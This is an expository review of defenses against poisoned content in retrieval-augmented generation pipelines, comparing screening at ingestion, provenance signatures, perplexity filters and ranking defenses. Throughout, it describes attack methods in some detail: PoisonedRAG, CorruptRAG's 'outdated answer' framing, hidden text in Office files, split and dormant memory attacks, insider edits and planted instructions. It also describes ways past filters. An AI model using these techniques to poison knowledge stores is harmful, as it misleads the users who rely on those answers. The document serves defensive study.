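# Where in a retrieval pipeline to place defenses against poisoned content

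## How poisoned content travels through a retrieval pipeline

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents for the passages closest to a question and gives them to a language model as context for its answer. Companies use RAG to let assistants answer from internal manuals and policies, and AI search engines use it to answer from the web. RAG gives the model access to information newer than its training data and tends to reduce invented answers. It also gives anyone who can get text into the store some control over the answers.

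Poisoned content is text that an attacker places in the store to change what the system answers or does. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on one such attack, lists the usual routes. Attackers can poison public sources through Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages and manipulation of search rankings, and private sources through company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party material. They need no access to the model, its instructions or the search software.

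A defender can act when a document enters the store, when software cuts it into pieces, when the system indexes and ranks those pieces, or when the model writes its answer. The choice matters because the defender has different evidence about the text at each stage.

### One document, from upload to answer

In a harmless case, a human-resources officer uploads a two-page leave policy to the document store behind a company's assistant. One sentence lets employees carry five unused days of leave into the next year if they take them by the end of March. Weeks later, an employee asks the assistant how many days carry over.

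Ingestion is everything that happens to the policy before anyone can search it. The system accepts the file, a parser extracts plain text from it, and cleaning code strips out page numbers and repeated headers. At this stage, the defender can see who uploaded the document and read all of it in its original form. Provenance, a record of where a text came from and who vouched for it, has to start here because later stages work on fragments that do not carry this information by themselves. Parsing also needs care because the extracted text can contain more than a person sees on the page. *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that hide text inside common file formats so that the parser carries it into the store.

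The system then cuts the text into chunks, which it will embed, search and retrieve as single units. Two pages might produce six or eight chunks. Neighbouring chunks often overlap so that a sentence at a boundary stays whole in at least one of them. The carry-over sentence might end up in the fourth chunk while the line restricting the policy to permanent staff stays in the third. At this stage the defender can still compare each chunk with the document around it, but can't yet know which chunks a question will bring together.

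Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (usually several hundred) that represents the text's meaning. Chunks on similar subjects get vectors that lie close together. The defender can now look for chunks in odd positions or for suspicious clusters. But closeness measures subject matter much better than truth, so a chunk granting five days and one granting fifteen would probably have nearly the same vector.

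The employee's question arrives only at the search stage. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defenses, write this step as

R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) },

where q is the query, D the store, E the embedding model and σ a similarity function such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The system scores every stored chunk Dᵢ against the query and keeps the best. Many systems first collect a few dozen candidates and pass them to a reranker, a slower model that processes query and chunk together and reorders the list. The k chunks that finally go to the model are the top-k; in most of the experiments below k is five.

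The model then produces an answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the model and P is the operator's instructions. With the fourth chunk of the policy in its context, the assistant answers that five days carry over until the end of March. At this last point, a defender can inspect the draft before the employee sees it, or have the model answer several times, each from a different subset of the chunks.

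| Stage | What the defender can examine | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and parsing | Source, uploader, original file, full text | The questions to come; the texts that will appear beside this one |
| Chunking | Full text, chunk boundaries, each chunk with its neighbours | Which chunks will reach the model together |
| Embedding | Each chunk's vector and its distance from other stored vectors | The query; whether the claim in the chunk is true |
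| Search | Query, similarity scores, rival chunks | How much weight the model will give each chunk |
| Reranking | Query and chunk side by side, rival chunks in order | The answer; whether chunks that agree have separate origins |
| Generation | Query, the top-k, one or more draft answers | Which side is right where chunks conflict; the sources, unless provenance has travelled with the chunks |

Further down the table, the defender has more context but tends to have less information about where a text came from. There is no query at upload, so the natural test is a per-document check, which judges each text alone. From search onward, the defender can also run a set-level check, which compares the retrieved texts with one another. A check at upload runs once per document, while a check at generation runs for every question as the user waits. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for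 Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes the extra model calls in two well-known late defenses, TrustRAG and RobustRAG, as too slow for real-time use.

### Selection and adoption

A poisoned text changes an answer only if the retriever selects it for the question and the model then repeats its claim or carries out its instruction. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and introduced the attack that most later work uses as a benchmark.

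Their attacker picks M target questions, chooses a wrong answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ, and adds a set of texts Γ to the store. The aim is to maximise

(1/M) Σ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ],

the share of target questions that the system answers as the attacker wants. In this expression E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) stands for the top-k chunks from the store after poisoning, and 𝟙 is 1 when the bracket holds and 0 otherwise. The two conditions can pull against each other. A text that merely echoed the question would rank very high and carry no false claim, so each PoisonedRAG text has one part that serves retrieval and another that serves the wrong answer.

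Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to each of three stores, Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They targeted 100 short factual questions in each store, and the system retrieved five texts at a time. The attacker could not read the store or query the model. In the black-box version, where the attacker also had no access to the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97, 99 and 91 percent of questions respectively when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, and on 88 to 99 percent across eight models. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters changed these rates little. A larger store gave little extra protection, with black-box success of 94 to 100 percent on 21 million passages cut from English Wikipedia.

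The comparison attacks show that both conditions are necessary. Texts that matched the question but made no claim filled the top five on all three datasets, but succeeded on only 2 to 6 percent of questions. Texts optimised only to make a model give the wrong answer never reached the top five and did no better. Plain false claims with nothing added to help retrieval still succeeded on 69 percent of questions in Natural Questions and 100 percent in HotpotQA, because a passage about the right subject often ranks high anyway. When Zou and colleagues put 1,000 other questions to the poisoned system, black-box poison appeared in the results for 0.3 percent of them and changed no answers, so an operator monitoring general answer quality would not have noticed the attack. Zou and colleagues also tried simple filters, which gave little protection.

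This set-up favours the attacker in one respect, because five poisoned texts compete for five places and the model sees almost nothing else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 50 Natural Questions queries without any attack and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five, so the correct answer often has little support to begin with. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the effect of adding more support. Using a language model to judge the answers, they first measured a 62 percent success rate for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, well below the original figure. After they added further texts containing the correct answer, success dropped to 11 percent. The original figure of roughly 90 percent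 therefore holds for questions for which the store contains few relevant texts.

Specialised stores fairly commonly return poisoned passages whose claims the model does not adopt in its answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a thesis on an assistant for UK building regulations, reports that one poisoned passage per target was enough to saturate retrieval, but that even five per target produced the false provision on only 33 of 150 targets.

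### Two measures, with five chunks

Attack success rate is the share of targeted queries on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Poison fraction is the share of the top-k retrieved chunks that are poisoned. Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to falsely tell employees that fifteen days of leave carry over. For one question, the system retrieves five chunks: the genuine policy, a staff FAQ, an old newsletter and two planted texts. The poison fraction is 2/5, or 40 percent. If the attacker targets ten questions and the assistant gives the false figure on seven, the attack success rate is 70 percent.

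In the 2024 preprint of *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues related the two measures directly by fixing the number of poisoned texts among the five retrieved and recording how often the black-box attack succeeded.

| Poisoned chunks among five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Success, Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
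| Success, HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| Success, MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

A single poisoned chunk against four clean ones already succeeds about half the time, and most of the effect comes from the first two poisoned chunks, so there is no sharp jump when they become the majority. That threshold still matters a great deal to defenders, because several set-level defenses assume that most of the retrieved texts are clean. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a filter that works after retrieval, requires poisoned texts to make up strictly less than half of the retrieved set, so with five chunks it can handle at most two poisoned ones. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a study of layered defenses, points out that an attacker with write access can easily exceed this limit by adding enough matching documents to fill the whole retrieval window.

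Attack success rate can also mislead. PoisonedRAG's main figures count any answer that contains the attacker's wording. In one case GPT-4 credited the wrong composer "in an alternate universe" and then named the right one, which still counted as a success. When people judged the answers instead, the black-box figure for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 percent, so the distortion there is small. It may be larger once a defense is running. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poison and with and without a defense, and separated answers that mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it. Some defenses produced the attacker's answer on questions where it had not appeared without the defense, and a drop in the average success rate hides these failures. The choice of scoring rule could also change which defense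 ranked best.

### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ first in what the text contains. Knowledge poisoning, as in PoisonedRAG, plants false statements for the model to repeat. Indirect prompt injection plants instructions, such as to ignore the other context or refuse to answer. Instructions are easier to detect than false statements because they look out of place in a reference document. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as a detector, and it caught 95 percent of texts with injected instructions but 10 percent of texts from their own attack, CorruptRAG, which makes claims but gives no instructions.

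CorruptRAG, the reference case for single-document attacks, allows the attacker one text per question, so at most 20 percent of the retrieved texts are poisoned when the system retrieves five. The poisoned text describes the correct answer as out of date, which exploits language models' tendency to prefer information presented as more recent. Across three datasets and four OpenAI models, the attack succeeded on 84 to 98 percent of questions, compared with 52 to 83 percent for black-box PoisonedRAG limited to one text. The success rate was similar when the system retrieved 30 texts, where one poisoned text is about 3 percent of the context. A defense that relies on clean texts outnumbering poisoned ones in a shared context therefore offers little protection, because this attack succeeds when clean texts are already the majority.

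More correct evidence weakened CorruptRAG. In the enlarged Natural Questions store of the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate of the stronger of its two versions fell from 88 to 50 percent, still far above PoisonedRAG's 11 percent. Newer single-document attacks have achieved comparable rates under easier conditions. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 61 to 91 percent, but its main experiments indexed only about 115 to 9,139 clean passages, so they provide little evidence about whether one text would be retrieved from among millions.

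Other attacks exploit what a defender cannot yet know, listed in the right-hand column of the first table. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) defines two of them for AI agents that keep a long-term memory, and the definitions also apply to document stores. A split attack spreads its content over several texts that each look harmless. In one example, three remarks about a company's software environments, made on separate occasions, together direct the agent to the attacker's server. A dormant attack, such as a stored note that matters only when someone prepares the month-end financial report, does no harm until a particular situation arises. In the paper's tests, checks at the moment of storage worked much better against direct attacks than against split or dormant ones.

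An insider edit gets past a check on the document's source. The human-resources officer, or someone using that account, changes "five" to "fifteen" in the genuine policy and uploads it again. The account is legitimate, the document is real, and nearly every word in it is true. *RAGShield* (2026), a system for government documents, blocks files at ingestion if they lack a valid cryptographic signature, but the paper concludes that provenance alone cannot stop an insider from altering figures. The system also compares each figure with other sources, which helps only where those sources report the same quantity.

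These categories overlap. A split attack may carry false facts or instructions, and an insider can plant a dormant text.

### Rival views on placement

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, finds defenses against poisoning at three stages of the pipeline. Researchers disagree about which stage deserves the most effort.

The argument for defending at ingestion is that poison in the store can affect every later query, and Xu and colleagues find few defenses at the points where such lasting harm begins. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) supports defending at embedding and ranking. It holds that defenses must operate at retrieval because the attacker alters neither the retriever nor the model and works only through what the search returns. Those who favor defending at generation rely on isolation, in which the model answers from each retrieved text separately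 and the system then combines the answers. This limits the influence of one bad text, however it got in. Chunking has fewer advocates, though a defender might hope that splitting a document also breaks up the attack. The argument for defending several stages at once is that an attack is less likely to get past all of them. *RAGShield* calculates that likelihood by multiplying the chances of slipping past each of its checks, which is valid only if the checks fail independently.

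## The case for screening documents at ingestion

A poisoned document that an operator rejects at ingestion cannot affect any later answer, and the check runs only once per document. *RAGShield*, the system for government documents, takes about 6 milliseconds to clean a document's text, compute its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) and verify a signature. At that rate, 100,000 documents take 10 minutes. Its search-time checks take about 10 milliseconds per question, so an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day spends that long on them every six days.

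Users wouldn't notice the delay from a fast check, so avoiding delay is a reason to screen at ingestion mainly when checks are slow. Nobody is waiting for an answer when a document arrives, so a language model can spend a minute on it, or an employee can phone the department that supposedly wrote it. Human checks are harder to organise later. Zou and colleagues considered having people inspect the retrieved texts after a wrong answer, but judged this impractical because wrong answers have many other causes.

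Checking every document even once can take a long time. When Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defense, they reworded the questions rather than the stored texts, because rewording the whole store would have taken too much computing. At one second of model time per text, processing the 2.7 million texts in their Natural Questions store one at a time would take 31 days. The operator must also repeat the work when a document changes or a better check becomes available. The case for screening at ingestion is therefore strongest for a collection like a company's policy library, which grows slowly and has known contributors, and much weaker for an index of the open web.

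Operators have a further reason to screen documents at ingestion if their RAG system also builds a knowledge graph. When a document arrives, a language model extracts entities from it, such as a product or a rule, and the relations between them. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), a study of attacks on these systems, points out that the context for an answer then mixes entities, relations, summaries and chunks. Defenses that filter or isolate single passages after retrieval are poorly suited to this mix. Removing a poisoned document later also means rebuilding the entire index in GraphRAG, the best-known system of this kind. In the study's attack, each planted relation affected between 2.3 and 3.4 target questions on average, depending on the dataset.

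### Hidden text in uploaded files

Screening has to start with the document loader, the program that turns files into text for a RAG system, because that is where hidden text gets in. Castagnaro and colleagues (2025) attacked document loaders in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, and *RAGShield* reports that these attacks succeeded 74.4 percent of the time across five major RAG frameworks. To affect an answer, the retriever must still select the hidden text and the model must adopt it.

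*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) demonstrates the problem in Office documents. In one test file, a compliance report, hidden text falsely claimed a security certification, and the description attached to a drawing falsely claimed approval as a vendor. Neither claim is visible when a person opens the report in the normal view. But two common extraction tools output the hidden text as ordinary report content, so the model could not tell it apart from the rest.

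The same paper describes an attack that works by omission. A manual gives its pressure limit outside the main body of the file, with the header, footer and footnote text. A reader sees this text on the page, but an extractor that processes only the main body drops it, so the model summarises the manual without the limit. A filter that searches the extracted text for suspicious content cannot find this attack, because the attacker has added nothing false.

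These weaknesses spread easily because many systems share the same software. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) names six popular frameworks, including Dify and RAGFlow, that use python-docx, one of the two tools that output the hidden certification claim.

One remedy is to clean the file before cutting it into chunks. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark built on web content, includes two such steps. A sanitiser removes hidden and off-screen elements, then Unicode normalisation deals with invisible and lookalike characters.

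Another remedy is to compare the text a parser extracts with what a reader would see. Software can render the page as an image, read the visible words with character recognition and flag any extracted text that isn't visible. The image is necessary because a manipulated font can display one character while the file contains another, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. *PhantomLint* (2025), a detector for instructions that parsers extract but readers can't see, found all of them in a test set of 16 PDF and 10 HTML documents. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers made the documents themselves using hiding methods they already knew. Every document also contained an instruction to a model, and a hidden false claim might be harder to recognise.

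Ordinary files also contain hidden text, which leads to false alarms. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* looked for 21 constructions that could carry such text in samples of 2,000 spreadsheets, 2,000 Word documents and 263 presentations. Sixteen were rare enough to serve as a warning sign. The other five, which include hidden columns and image descriptions, appeared in 2.75 to 16.5 percent of files. Holding back every file with the most common one would send about 1,650 of every 10,000 files of that format to review, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The paper suggests labelling text by the part of the file it came from, so that the model can give less weight to text that readers never see.

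*RAGShield* uses a threshold instead. It measures the share of a document that disappears during cleaning,

δ(d) = 1 − |clean(d)| / |d|,

and flags a document when δ exceeds 0.05 and blocks it above 0.20. A threshold of this kind misses short insertions. If the two-page leave policy has 6,000 visible characters and someone hides a sentence of 120, δ is about 0.02 and the document passes. The defense then depends on whether the cleaning step removed the sentence. *RAGShield* stopped all eight hidden-text documents in its test, but the paper describes the cleaning it implemented as the stripping of zero-width characters, which is only one of many ways to hide text.

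### Filters that judge the wording

Once the parser has produced an accurate copy of the text, the operator can search it for signs of an attack. An instruction detector is a classifier or language model that checks each text for commands meant for an AI system. It has to let through many harmless commands, such as a leave policy's instructions to its readers. The CorruptRAG tests showed that such a detector can catch most injected instructions and still miss most false claims.

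Perplexity filters look for unnatural wording. A language model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and the perplexity of a text of N words is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity filter flags texts whose perplexity is above some threshold. Perplexity is high when the words are hard to predict, as in a string of unrelated terms that an attacker has optimised to rank well. Researchers usually score such filters by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

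Zou and colleagues computed the perplexity of every clean text in their stores and of every PoisonedRAG text. The poisoned texts did not score higher, and any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean ones. *TriShieldRAG*, citing the curves in the original paper, gives the AUC as 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. Both values are well below chance, so the poisoned texts usually had lower perplexity than the clean ones. Zou and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 wrote the part of each text that carries the false claim, and the rest, in the black-box version, is the target question.

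A score that is so reliably wrong is still informative, because it can be reversed. A filter that flagged unusually smooth texts would have had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.88 on the same data. But it would also flag well-edited documents, and an attacker could probably defeat it by writing a little more clumsily.

Other measurements differ. *GraphRAG under Fire* found an AUC of 0.53 for poison written by GPT-4o and 0.68 for poison written by the smaller Llama 3.1-8B. In the Llama case, a filter that caught 80 percent of the poison also flagged 60 percent of the clean text. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, which presents a newer attack, reports that a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of 0.9 or more against earlier attacks. Part of the difference may come from the choice of attack, because some earlier methods insert strings of nearly random words. The measurements are also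 hard to compare because Zou and colleagues and *GraphRAG under Fire* both name cl100k_base as the model behind their perplexity scores. It is a tokenizer, which splits text into units and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which language model supplied them.

Even a much better filter could still flag mostly clean texts, because poisoned ones are so rare. The attack on Natural Questions added 500 texts to about 2.7 million. A filter that caught all 500 and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of clean texts would produce about 27,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged texts would be poisoned.

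Duplicate removal is meant to stop attacks that plant several texts for the same question. Zou and colleagues computed a SHA-256 hash for each text in the poisoned store and deleted texts whose hashes matched. Attack success did not change on any of the three datasets, in either the black-box or the white-box version. On Natural Questions, it stayed at 97 percent for both. The black-box texts for one question all begin with that question, but a language model wrote the rest of each one separately, and a single different character changes the hash. CorruptRAG plants only one text per question, so even a looser similarity test would find no second copy.

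Combining several such signals has not solved the problem. An attacker who changed only the formatting got all 500 test documents past *TriShieldRAG*'s ingestion filter.

### Checking the source instead of the claim

These results point to the main objection to screening at ingestion, which is that a false sentence can look the same as a true one. The leave policy with "fifteen" has the same grammar, length and tone as the policy with "five". A defender could try to check the claim itself, but companies often build a store because it holds facts that no public source has. *GraphRAG under Fire* considers misinformation detectors unsuitable because they rely on outside references such as Wikipedia, while many graph-based systems use private, specialised collections.

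*RAGShield* responds that the operator can check who vouched for a document without judging whether its content is true. More fluent writing does not give a poisoned document a valid signature from an approved source.

The simplest version is an allowlist. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* registers every official document in a manifest with its name, source and hash, and a filter withholds text chunks from any document not on the list. The filter does not assess content. In the configuration used, it showed no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, though by a margin of only 0.36 points. A variant that handled the knowledge graph differently lost 32 points.

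An allowlist also excludes genuine documents that nobody has registered yet. The thesis tested the effect of this by leaving a legitimate amendment off the manifest, and again found no measurable loss of accuracy. However, the system had already copied the amendment's wording into the descriptions of entities and relations in its graph, which no filter checked, and the wording reached the model in 14 of the 16 cases that the thesis could measure. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that excluding genuine documents is harmless. The thesis recommends that organisations enforce the list before indexing, through an authenticated and logged admission process. This is a good argument for checking provenance at ingestion, since a document that never enters the system leaves no copies in it.

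A signature lets the operator check automatically that a document came from an approved source and that nobody has altered it since. *RAGShield* attaches a record to each document,

A(d) = ⟨h, s, τ, k, t, σ⟩,

where h is the hash of the cleaned text, s the source, τ a trust level, k the fingerprint of the signing key and t the time. The source creates σ, the signature, by applying its private key to h, s and t. At ingestion, the system recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. An altered text no longer matches its hash, and an outsider without the private key cannot make a valid signature for a new one. The trust level runs from 1.0 for documents such as the US Code through 0.8 for agency publications and 0.3 for public comments to 0.1 for unsigned material. Each chunk inherits the level of its document.

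The paper tests this against attackers with increasing access. The provenance layer in the table stops T4 because it includes the cleaning step described earlier.

| Tier | What the attacker does | Success, no defense | Success, provenance layer only | Success, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Adds unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| T2 | Adds documents with forged signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
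| T3 | Adds false documents with an insider's valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| T4 | Hides text in a document with a valid signature | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| T5 | Knows the defense, signs validly and adds false supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| T6 | Replaces existing documents with altered versions | not reported | not reported | 17.5% |

The result against outsiders fully matches the prediction in the reply, though it follows almost directly from the experiment's design. The experiment was small, with 500 stored passages and 200 questions, and it used simulated signatures. The attacks were also weak, succeeding on at most 13 percent of questions without any defense, compared with 90 percent or more for PoisonedRAG.

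*RAGShield* also offers a formal bound. If p is the share of stored documents with valid signatures and ASR₀ is the attack success rate without the defense, then outsiders should achieve at most

ASR ≤ (1 − p) · ASR₀.

This formula doesn't hold if the system still accepts new unsigned documents. It implies that signing 99 percent of the store would cut attack success by 99 percent. But the 500 PoisonedRAG texts made up less than 0.02 percent of the Natural Questions store and succeeded on 97 percent of the target questions, so an unsigned 1 percent leaves far more room than an attacker needs. If the system rejects every new unsigned document, outsiders can't add anything, whatever the value of p.

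Few organisations can impose that condition today. *RAGShield* acknowledges that most government documents have no signing system, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register. As a stopgap, the paper proposes accepting weaker evidence, such as a secure connection to the expected web address, and capping the document's trust level at 0.5. This is sensible, but it again lets in documents from anyone who can publish at that address.

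### Insiders and sources that anyone can edit

Provenance alone gave no protection against insiders because their signatures were genuine. In tiers T3 and T5, attack success was the same with the provenance layer as with no defense. The full system also compared each new document with those already in the store, which reduced attack success to zero in both tiers. That comparison needs an initially clean store. Attack success rose to 5.7 percent when the test store already contained 5 percent poison, and to 12.9 percent when it contained 10 percent.

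In T6, an insider edits figures in documents the system has already accepted, and this attack defeated every layer. The paper proposes recording the hash of each accepted document and requiring a new signature for any change. This would reveal a silent edit, but an insider with a signing key could sign the altered version too, so the measure seems likely to help only if a second person has to approve the change.

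Signatures do make it easier to find the culprit afterwards. *RAGShield* counts this as part of its protection against insiders, with the formula

P(defense) = D + (1 − D) · F,

where D is the chance that the content checks detect the attack and F the chance that investigators later trace it. The formula is generous. If D is 0 and F is 0.9, it gives 90 percent protection even though every false answer has reached a user. Tracing may deter employees who fear dismissal. It will deter an outsider with a stolen account much less.

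A trusted source can also carry poisoned content if it lets the public write to it. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) tested this on commercial products by inventing a person, publishing a profile on LinkedIn and Wikipedia, and confirming that both ChatGPT and Perplexity repeated the invented details. These services list their sources to earn users' trust, but attackers can use those lists to choose where to publish. An invented person is an easy case for the attacker because no genuine text about that person competes for a place in the results, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edit would make these products misstate a well-documented fact.

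Trusting a whole website has limits. A valid signature on a copy of Wikipedia would prove only that the text came from Wikipedia. To be useful, a provenance record would have to identify the account behind each edit, and the operator would need some reason to trust that account. The operator then has to judge whether the author is honest and still controls the account, instead of whether the text is true. That is usually easier to do for twelve people in a human-resources department than for the editors of an encyclopedia.

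### Quarantine and credibility labels

Operators can quarantine a doubtful document instead of accepting or rejecting it immediately. The system records which check flagged the document and keeps it out of the search index until a person decides what to do with it. The reviewer needs to see the extracted text next to the original page, because someone who opened only the Office file of the compliance report above could approve its certification claim without seeing it.

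Quarantine also delays legitimate updates. If the company raises its carry-over limit from five days to eight and the new policy sits in quarantine for a week, the assistant gives the old answer until the policy is released. Reviewers also become careless when the queue is long, so quarantine works best when the checks that trigger it raise few false alarms. A missing signature is a good trigger in an organisation that signs everything, but high perplexity and the more common hidden-text constructions are poor ones.

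Some documents will remain doubtful after review, and the operator may still need them. With credibility labels, the system can keep such a document and give the model a rating of its trustworthiness. The best-known evidence for these labels, cited in the building-regulations thesis, is a result from *GraphRAG under Fire*. That paper's attack, GRAGPoison, plants a false relation that several questions depend on, along with further relations that support it. Without a defense, it succeeded on 89.2 percent of target questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Success fell to 45.7 percent when the only change was a sentence added to every text in the store, rating its trustworthiness as 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones.

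This is a large effect for one added sentence, but the researchers planted the poison and assigned the scores themselves. The test therefore measures how a system responds to accurate labels, not whether an operator could produce them. It covers one dataset, and the paper gives no figure for how the labels affected correct answers. Nearly half the attacks still succeeded when the poison was scored low, whereas an operator who knew which texts were planted could have rejected them and stopped every attack. Labels therefore make most sense for text that the operator needs but can't verify. They would not help against a signed document from a dishonest insider, which would score 5 out of 5 and might be more persuasive as a result.

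## The case for defending embeddings and ranking

Every attacker needs the search step to select the poisoned text, whether they are an insider or an outsider and whether they plant false facts or instructions. Defending the ranking therefore protects a step that all of these attacks depend on.

Search is also the first point at which the system has both the question and the competing texts, and the last point before the model processes them. A catering notice with a stray sentence about annual leave may look harmless in the store, but it looks much odder at the top of the results for a question about leave, above the leave policy.

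Many operators rent the model that writes the answers and cannot modify it, but they can still change the ranking. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) adds that defending retrieval takes less computation, because embedding models are much smaller than the language models that write answers, whereas isolation needs a separate run of the large model for each retrieved text. Isolation also assumes that each relevant text is enough to answer the question alone, an assumption that fails when the answer depends on two documents.

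### Averaging fragments and masking words

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defenses, RAGPart and RAGMask, against one kind of poisoned document, which is unrelated to the question but contains added words that make the retriever select it. An online seller might add such words to get a product listed for unrelated searches.

A fragment of a document usually gets a vector close to that of the whole document, and RAGPart relies on this. It cuts each document into N fragments, embeds each one, and averages the vectors of every possible group of g fragments. With five fragments and groups of three, each document has ten vectors instead of one. RAGPart then runs one search per group and keeps the documents that appear most often in the ten result lists.

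Suppose a fragment's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's vector. The score of an averaged vector is then the average of its fragments' scores. All five fragments of the genuine leave policy score 0.5. Four fragments of the catering notice score 0.1, and the attacker's added words raise the fifth to 0.9. Six of the ten groups of three contain that fragment, and each scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. The other four score 0.1. The policy scores 0.5 in every group, so it ranks above the notice in all ten searches.

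If the attacker poisons two fragments, three groups contain both, and these score 0.63 and beat the policy. With three poisoned fragments, the notice wins seven searches out of ten. Pathmanathan and colleagues express this as a general condition. If a group counts as lost when at least two of its fragments are poisoned, the defense holds for n poisoned fragments as long as

C(N, g) − C(N − n, g) − n · C(N − n, g − 1) < ½ · C(N, g),

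where C(N, g) is the number of ways to choose g fragments from N. For groups of three from five, the left side is 0, 3 and 7 for one, two and three poisoned fragments, and the right side is 5. This falls short of a guarantee, because the system keeps several documents and a poisoned one can get in by coming fourth or fifth in many of the lists.

Embedding the fragments before averaging them limits the attacker's influence. If the system instead joined the text of three fragments and embedded the result, the attacker's words could dominate every group that contained them, so one poisoned fragment could spoil six groups out of ten. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this simpler version with the retriever Contriever on FiQA, a collection of 57,638 financial texts. Their strongest attack got poison into the results for 94 percent of questions without a defense, 77 percent with the simpler version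 and 11 percent with RAGPart.

RAGMask works after the question arrives, on a longer list of candidates than the model will receive. It hides a short run of tokens (words or parts of words) in a candidate, embeds the remaining text and measures its similarity to the question again. If the similarity has fallen by at least a threshold δ, the system deletes those tokens. It repeats this along the whole text, then ranks the cleaned versions. The catering notice might score 0.70 in full and 0.25 with the attacker's ten tokens hidden, so the system would delete them and the notice would drop out of the results. Hiding any ten tokens of the leave policy would change its score very little, because many other sentences also match the question.

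The tests covered two datasets (FiQA and Natural Questions), four retrievers and four attacks. Two attacks used the retriever's gradients to choose tokens to add to the document. One put these tokens together and the other scattered them through the text. A third attack copied the question into the document. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, used a language model trained to paraphrase the document so that the retriever would select it. The table gives averages over retrievers and attacks. RAGPart used groups of three from five fragments.

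| | No defense | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in the results, Natural Questions | 58.8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Poison in the results, FiQA | 64.9% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Poison in the results, worst single combination | 95% | 14% | 9% |
| Relevant document in the results, no attack, Natural Questions | 74.0% | 49.3% | 60.8% |
| Relevant document in the results, no attack, FiQA | 58.5% | 39.0% | 43.8% |

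The first three rows count questions for which a poisoned text reached the results, whether or not it would have changed the answer, so they are not comparable with the attack success rates elsewhere. They are very good results for keeping out unrelated documents.

The last two rows show how much the defenses harm normal retrieval. Depending on the retriever and dataset, RAGPart lowered the share of questions with a relevant document in the results by 16 to 37 percentage points, and RAGMask lowered it by 9 to 20. With the retriever ANCE on Natural Questions, RAGPart cut it from 55 to 18 percent. Pathmanathan and colleagues call the loss minimal, which seems generous, since it would affect every question, including the vast majority that nobody is attacking. The cause is probably that a genuine document often answers a question in one paragraph, and averaging dilutes that paragraph just as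 it dilutes poison.

Tuning can reduce the loss of relevant documents. In one FiQA experiment with AdvRAGgen, a strict RAGMask threshold (δ = 0.01, with ten tokens hidden at a time) cut retrieved poison from 95 to 7 percent, but also cut retrieval of relevant documents from 74 to 66 percent. A loose threshold of 0.1 lost no relevant documents but left poison at 49 percent. Hiding 25 tokens at a time with a threshold of 0.05 gave a much better trade-off, with 9 percent poison and 71 percent relevant documents. However, an operator would need sample attacks to find such a setting, and it may not suit another collection.

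Neither defense has been tested against a fully adaptive attacker. The attack that scattered its tokens comes closest, and it reached the results for at most 9 percent of questions under either defense. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that overcoming the averaging would require unusually long vectors, which are hard to produce and easy to detect, but they did not test this.

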